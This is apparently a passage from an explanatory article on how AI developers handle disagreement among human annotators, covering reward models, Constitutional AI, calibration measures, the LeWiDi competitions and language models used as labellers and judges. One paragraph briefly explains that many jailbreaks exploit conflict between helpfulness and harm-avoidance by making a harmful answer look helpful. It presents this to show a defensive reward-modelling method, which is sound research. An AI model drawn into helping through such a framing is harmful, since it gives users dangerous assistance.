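The theorem assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any reply any score. Real datasets often contain only one pair of replies per request. For that pair alone, the Borda winner is the reply the majority chose, and an effect like the one with C can arise only through what the model learns from similar requests. The proof doesn't address how often this happens in deployed chatbots.

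### Reward models that keep several views

Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. If every annotator would score one reply at 2, while half would score another at 5 and half at −1, both replies average 2. A cautious developer can use the predicted ranges to choose the first reply because no annotator objects to it.

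They tried this on a dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful and honest reply and others the one that better avoided assisting with harmful requests. The model had no information about the two sets of instructions, but its ranges of predicted scores widened where the instructions conflicted. Many "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a chatbot break its rules, exploit this conflict by making a harmful answer look helpful. Choosing cautiously among the predicted scores made the reward model much less likely to prefer the jailbroken reply.

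Disagreements over chatbot replies seem to involve taste as much as safety. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Michael Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets. Most cases came from unclear requests or differences over style, such as how long a reply should be, rather than from annotators' mistakes. Standard reward models could not distinguish a reply that everyone preferred from one that only a majority preferred. A chatbot that gets the same reward in both cases will learn the majority's style as if it were simply better.

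To adapt models to different people, developers need to know who preferred which replies. The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links 1,500 people in 75 countries to their ratings of replies from 21 language models. The participants described their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot, and they chose their own topics for about 8,000 conversations. Because the topics varied, a difference between two groups' ratings may reflect what they asked about as well as their standards.

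*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, a 2025 paper by André Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes one way to use such records. Its reward model learns features that all users share and weights them differently for each person. The model can then rank the same replies in opposite orders for two people, and a new user needs to supply only enough comparisons to estimate their weights. The advantage over a single reward model grew with the number of annotators and with how much their preferences differed.

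Personal weights work well for a preference such as wanting short answers. They are less suitable when one person's preference affects someone else, such as a user wanting help harassing a colleague. They can also fit noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found that some people scored the same reply very differently on different occasions, and a model with few ratings per person could fit that inconsistency as if it were a real preference.

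### Written principles

Developers can also replace some of the votes with rules. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own replies to fit a written list of principles. The model then compares pairs of replies, applying a principle from the list each time, and its choices train the reward model in place of people's judgments about harm. In the original version, people still judged which replies were more helpful.

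Written principles, like prescriptive instructions for annotators, are open to challenge but don't cover every case. Where a principle is vague, the model that applies it uses its own interpretation every time. If the model misapplies a principle, it will do so far more consistently than a crowd would, and people may mistake that consistency for agreement.

Two principles can also support different replies, as when an honest reply would hurt somebody's feelings. Training still gives each reply a single score, so the score reflects somebody's ordering of the principles, whether or not anybody wrote that ordering down.

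The developer normally chooses the list of principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, instead asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals, then trained a model on the resulting list. Roughly half of the ideas in the public's list matched ideas in Anthropic's own.

The organisers kept proposals that were popular across groups of voters and left out divisive ones, such as whether an AI should put the common good before individual liberty. In 2005, the PASCAL organisers had similarly left out sentence pairs that annotators disagreed on. A benchmark can omit controversial items, but a chatbot will still have to respond when people ask it about liberty and the common good.

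## Scoring models when the labels disagree

Developers usually test a model by how often it gives the gold label, however they trained it. If six people in ten call a comment toxic, a model that answers "toxic" scores 100% on that comment, although four in ten disagree. No other answer would match more people, so the model's agreement with individual people can't exceed 60% on this comment.

The same limit applies to a whole dataset. The best a model can do with one answer per item is to give the most popular label every time, and some people will still disagree:

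error floor = 1 − (largest label share), averaged over all items

Two people usually agree with each other less often than a model that predicts the majority label agrees with a person. If 60% of people consider a comment toxic and 40% do not, two random people agree about it 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but a model that labels it toxic agrees with a random person 60% of the time. A model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge of toxicity than they are.

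### Ceilings estimated from a few annotators

Calculating the error floor requires the label shares in the whole population, and a small panel usually shows more agreement than the population it comes from. Three random annotators will be unanimous about the 60/40 comment 28% of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the largest share averages 0.28 × 1 + 0.72 × 2/3 = 0.76. A researcher with many such comments would estimate the error floor at 24%, when it is 40%. With five annotators per comment, the estimate would be 30%.

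Slips have the opposite effect, because they make people seem to disagree where they don't. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) studied both problems on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with about three annotators each. With the emotions grouped into seven categories, the uncorrected floor on the error rate was 26%. A standard correction for small panels raised it to 39%. A widely used classifier was wrong 39% of the time, so it could improve by about 13 percentage points under the first estimate but not at all under the second.

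Inoshita then divided each comment's annotators into two groups, estimated the floor from one and scored the classifier on the other. The estimated share of the classifier's errors that no model could have avoided ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on how the calculation handled small panels and slips. The true share cannot exceed 100%, so a higher figure means that the floor was overestimated. Inoshita's only firm conclusion is that at least a third of the errors were unavoidable.

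On a dataset of offensive language with five annotators per item, the range was 41% to 64%. The low figure comes from a calculation that treats much of the disagreement as slips, and Inoshita acknowledges that with so few annotators, the effect of slips can't be fully separated from that of small panels. Repeated labels, like those behind Gordon and colleagues' corrected scores, would help separate the two. Without them, it is hard to support a claim that a classifier has reached the human ceiling.

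### What each measure rewards

*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that researchers who trained models on conflicting labels still mostly scored them against gold labels. It describes two alternatives. The first compares the model's probabilities with the shares of annotators who chose each label. The second, which Valerio Basile had proposed a year earlier, has the model predict each annotator's label separately and checks each prediction against the label that annotator gave.

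The table shows how three models would score on a comment that six of ten annotators called toxic. The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares, so it is 0 for a perfect prediction.

| Model's prediction | Gold label | Manhattan distance | Individual labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone says "toxic" | Correct | 0.8 | 4 of 10 |
| Six say "toxic", but the model picks the six at random | Correct | 0 | 4.8 of 10 on average |
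| The right label for each person | Correct | 0 | 0 |

These models have the same accuracy. The distance measures how well a model predicts the number of people who object, while the individual score also depends on predicting which people they are. A model that predicts the right split but can't identify who objects does worse on individual labels than one that always predicts the majority label. Scoring only individual predictions would therefore push a model towards the majority label whenever it can't distinguish the annotators.

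Cross-entropy, the loss from the previous section, also compares shares, but it is awkward as a score. A perfect prediction for the 60/40 comment gets 0.97, while a model that gives 90% to the right label on a unanimous comment gets a better score of 0.15, so averages depend heavily on how contested a dataset is. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. If everyone rates a comment 4, the distance is 1 for a prediction of 3 and 3 for a prediction of 1.

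In 2009, Beata Beigman Klebanov and Eyal Beigman proposed testing models only on items that annotators largely agree about. Basile and colleagues object that this improves scores by hiding what the task is like. The restriction does limit the use of gold labels to the items where they are most defensible, but developers can get the same benefit without discarding any items by scoring agreed and contested ones separately.

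*Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) tested models on 300 TikTok posts about a German state election. Annotators agreed fairly well on whether a post was political and whether it concerned Saxony, so the study scored models against the majority label on those questions. On three others, including whether a post was intolerant, it compared the models' label shares with the annotators'. The 12-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 did about equally well on the first two questions. On intolerance, the smaller version did better, with an average squared error of 0.17 compared with 0.31 for the larger one.

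Ruiz and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models often capture disagreement better. This holds mostly for Gemma. In the other family they tested, Qwen 2.5 VL, the largest model did best in four of six comparisons on the contested questions. They also classified whole questions as contested, rather than individual posts, so annotators may have been unanimous about many of the posts under those questions.

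### Calibration when people disagree

A model's confidence is useful if it matches how often the model is right. Forecasters call this calibration: of all the days with a 70% chance of rain, it should rain on 70%. The usual measure sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of items in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

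Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that measuring calibration against the majority label is misleading when annotators disagree. Suppose annotators split 60/40 on each of 100 comments, and a model correctly assigns 60% probability to the majority label every time. Its prediction matches the majority label on all 100 comments, so its accuracy is 100%, its confidence is 60% and its calibration error is 0.40. To reduce that error to zero, the model would have to assign 100% probability to the majority label, which would misrepresent the annotators' opinions.

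They tested this on the SNLI items of ChaosNLI. The last column is half the Manhattan distance, averaged over the items.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Distance from human shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa with adjusted confidence | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| The human shares themselves | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

By the usual measure, the human shares are the worst calibrated of the three, with an error of 0.25. Since their accuracy is 100%, their average confidence must be 75%, so on average 75% of people chose the most popular label. No model giving one answer per item could agree with individual annotators more often than that.

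The adjustment in the second row is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. It nearly eliminated the calibration error but hardly brought the model closer to the human shares. The model made fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities on each item with the shares of annotators who chose each label, along with the order of the labels and the entropy. A simpler method, which can miss errors on individual items, would keep ordinary calibration and count an answer as right if it matches one randomly chosen annotator. A model that assigns 60% to a label chosen by 60% of annotators would then be right 60% of the time. But if half of the comments are toxic to 90% of people and the other half to 30%, a model that assigns a 60% probability of toxicity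 to every comment would also pass, despite being off by 30 percentage points each time. Only several labels per item would reveal these errors.

Ordinary calibration is still a legitimate way to estimate how likely a panel's verdict is to match the model's. A platform that sends appeals to a panel might want to know this.

### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

Three public competitions, known as LeWiDi, have tried out these measures. The first, in 2021, combined six existing datasets of language and images. More than 100 teams downloaded the data, but few submitted results. The second focused on subjective tasks such as detecting misogyny and hate speech, for which *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) calls training on aggregated labels "obviously inappropriate". Thirty teams submitted predictions.

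The third edition of the Learning with Disagreements shared task added textual entailment, among other tasks. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 15 teams on four datasets. Teams could predict the label shares, each annotator's labels, or both. The table gives the best score for each kind of prediction, followed by the score of a baseline that always predicts the most common answer in the training data. Lower scores are better.

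| Dataset | Items | Distance from label shares | Error on individual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 0.75 (baseline 1.17) | 0.16 (0.24) |
| Irony in nine languages, yes or no | 18,778 | 0.42 (0.52) | 0.29 (0.32) |
| Paraphrases, rated from −5 to 5 | 500 | 0.98 (3.23) | 0.08 (0.36) |
| Entailment, from VariErr | 500 | 0.23 (0.60) | 0.12 (0.35) |

The rows use different measures, so they can't be compared. For the two rating scales, the error on individual labels is given as a fraction of the scale's length. The best system was off by about 0.8 points per sarcasm rating, and the baseline was off by about 1.2.

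Opt-ICL, a system by Taylor Sorensen and Yejin Choi, came first overall in both tasks. They trained a language model on more than 40 other datasets with a lot of disagreement, then on each competition dataset. To predict a person's label, the prompt includes as many of that person's earlier labels as fit. The runner-up, DeMeVa, used ten examples per person. Twinhter, a much smaller system based on BERT, learned from pairs of texts and annotators and had the best scores on paraphrases and entailment.

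All three systems predicted individual labels first and added them up to get the shares. This is sensible here because the "correct" shares come from annotators the systems had already seen in training. It may not work as well for predicting how new annotators would vote. On the irony data, which had 506 annotators, only Opt-ICL predicted individual labels significantly better than the baseline.

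The two small datasets had the same four annotators throughout, and the best systems also used the annotators' written explanations. If the explanations for the test items were available too, the task was much easier, since an explanation often reveals the label. One team used a different method for entailment and tied for first place at predicting the shares. It had a language model write 128 explanations for each item and measured how many different meanings they contained, expecting ambiguous items to produce more varied explanations.

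Opt-ICL's predictions improved greatly when it was given a person's earlier labels, but demographics made almost no difference. This agrees with Orlikowski and colleagues' findings, although another team's smaller model did improve when given annotators' nationality and ethnicity. Asking a language model to answer as "a 34-year-old woman" evidently works much less well than showing it how a particular woman has labelled ten other texts.

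### When the system has to decide

When 60% of annotators call a comment toxic, a moderation system must still either remove it or leave it up. A developer may therefore reasonably ask why the system should be scored on anything but its decisions.

The best decision often depends on what share of people would choose each label. Suppose a platform considers leaving a comment up for one person who finds it toxic three times as bad as removing it for one person who doesn't. If p is the share who find it toxic, removal is better when 3p > 1 − p, or when p is above 25%. The platform should then remove a comment that 30% of people find toxic and keep one that 5% find toxic. Both have the gold label "clean", so a model would score best on accuracy against gold labels by treating them alike.

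The objection still has some force. With this threshold, a model that predicts 70% when the true share is 90% makes the right decision, while one that predicts 24% when the true share is 26% makes the wrong one, even though its prediction is much closer. A developer who knows how harmful each kind of error is should score the decisions by that harm, and can use the distance between the predicted and true shares when the harm is unknown or differs between users. Either way, someone has to decide how harmful each kind of error is, because the labels don't determine it.

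### Language models in place of annotators

Language models now label a lot of data that people used to label. On ChaosNLI, the combined answers of 32 models approximated the split among human annotators about as well as the answers of a handful of people would. Studies of other tasks also find that models reproduce disagreement poorly.

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, had four models label 2,000 GoEmotions comments 40 times each and compared the distribution of their answers with that of the annotators' labels. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the distance used for ChaosNLI) was between 0.45 and 0.59 for the four models and 0.30 for a small RoBERTa model trained on the dataset. The entropy of the four models' answers correlated only weakly with the entropy of the human labels (0.20 to 0.24, compared with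 0.47 for RoBERTa).

The four models got labels wrong as well as the uncertainty, contrary to what the title suggests. Even on comments where every annotator chose the same emotion, the models' divergence was 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Three of the four chose disapproval and annoyance too often and "neutral" too rarely. They seem to use the categories differently from the annotators, which training on the dataset would correct. All four were small or inexpensive models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger ones might do better. With only three to five annotators per comment, the share choosing each emotion is a rough estimate, so no model could reach a divergence of zero.

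Step-by-step reasoning has mixed effects on how well models predict disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 set-ups on three tasks. Models did worse when they used the kind of reasoning that developers train by rewarding answers a program can check, plausibly because training on problems with one right answer teaches a model to settle on one answer. Prompting ordinary chatbots to think step by step helped. But Chen and colleagues found that written reasoning nearly always brought reasoning models closer to the share of annotators who chose each label in ChaosNLI, so the effect may depend on the task or the measure.

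A developer might only want to know which comments people will disagree about, for example to send them to a larger panel. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained small models to predict this from the text. The correlation between predicted and actual variance was about 0.45 for hate speech, 0.39 for offensiveness, and 0.31 for toxicity on Kumar and colleagues' data. A variance calculated from five ratings is a very rough estimate, so noise in the labels is probably part of the reason the correlations aren't higher.

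They also report an F1 of 0.92 at predicting whether annotators disagree at all about a toxicity comment. About 85% of those comments have some disagreement, so a program that always answered "yes" would also score 0.92.

Variance doesn't distinguish mild scatter from two opposed camps very well, so Zhang and Çöltekin define an opposition index:

index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

Here P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of ratings at the bottom, middle and top of the scale. The index is 1 if half the annotators choose the bottom and half the top, and 0 if at least one end gets no ratings. Comments with a high index, for which a single label misrepresents the most people, were the hardest to predict, and the models tended to underestimate them.

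### Models as judges

Developers also use language models to grade other models' replies, and check these judges against human ratings. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), professional writers wrote everyday conversations and language models proposed the next turn. Five annotators rated each proposal on whether it was reasonable and how closely it resembled the writer's own turn. All five gave the same rating about a quarter of the time. The table shows how often a model judge matched the most common human rating.

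| Annotators who gave the most common rating | People | Model judge, five-point scale | Model judge, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 47% | 34% | 76% |
| Three or four of five | 69% | 38% | 80% |
| All five | 100% | 63% | 93% |

Subasic and colleagues take this as evidence that human disagreement measures how difficult an item is. But some of the pattern is arithmetic, because when fewer than half of the people give the most common rating, a judge as good as a typical person would also match it less than half the time.

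The judge using the five-point scale fell furthest behind people on the easiest items, trailing by 37 points where everyone agreed and by 13 where agreement was weakest. Contested labels can't explain the 37-point gap. The yes-or-no figures look better partly because there are fewer ways to be wrong. They are also harder to interpret because for some items the most common rating got only two votes out of five. That is impossible with two options, so the researchers must have grouped the items by ratings on a longer scale.

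### Judging research proposals

Some judgments are so difficult that experts barely agree on them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions, counting only preferences that a researcher felt strongly confident about. Some disputes were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised the estimated agreement to 77%.

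To get that estimate, they took a score for each proposal from a random member of the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. The two scores could come from different people, one of whom might be stricter. Agreement was 83% when the same person had scored both proposals, but this was the case for only 50 of the 92 pairs. A model could exceed both figures, since a model that predicted the experts' shared view could match the labels more often than any one expert does.

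The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs, and most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score below 40% or above 60% about one time in twenty, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

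Fable 5 seems to have been applying a different standard from the experts, not just guessing. It matched them on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it matched them on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Guessing would produce four or fewer matches less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on such pairs, models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question.

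It is also unclear how much weight the experts' labels deserve. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either people or models could form a considered opinion in that time. Confident agreement after a short discussion may reflect fashions in the field as well as good judgment.

Judgments about research proposals, unlike those about toxic comments, can sometimes be checked against results. *TasteVal* (2026) scores judgments about experiments by how the experiments turned out rather than by what experts preferred.
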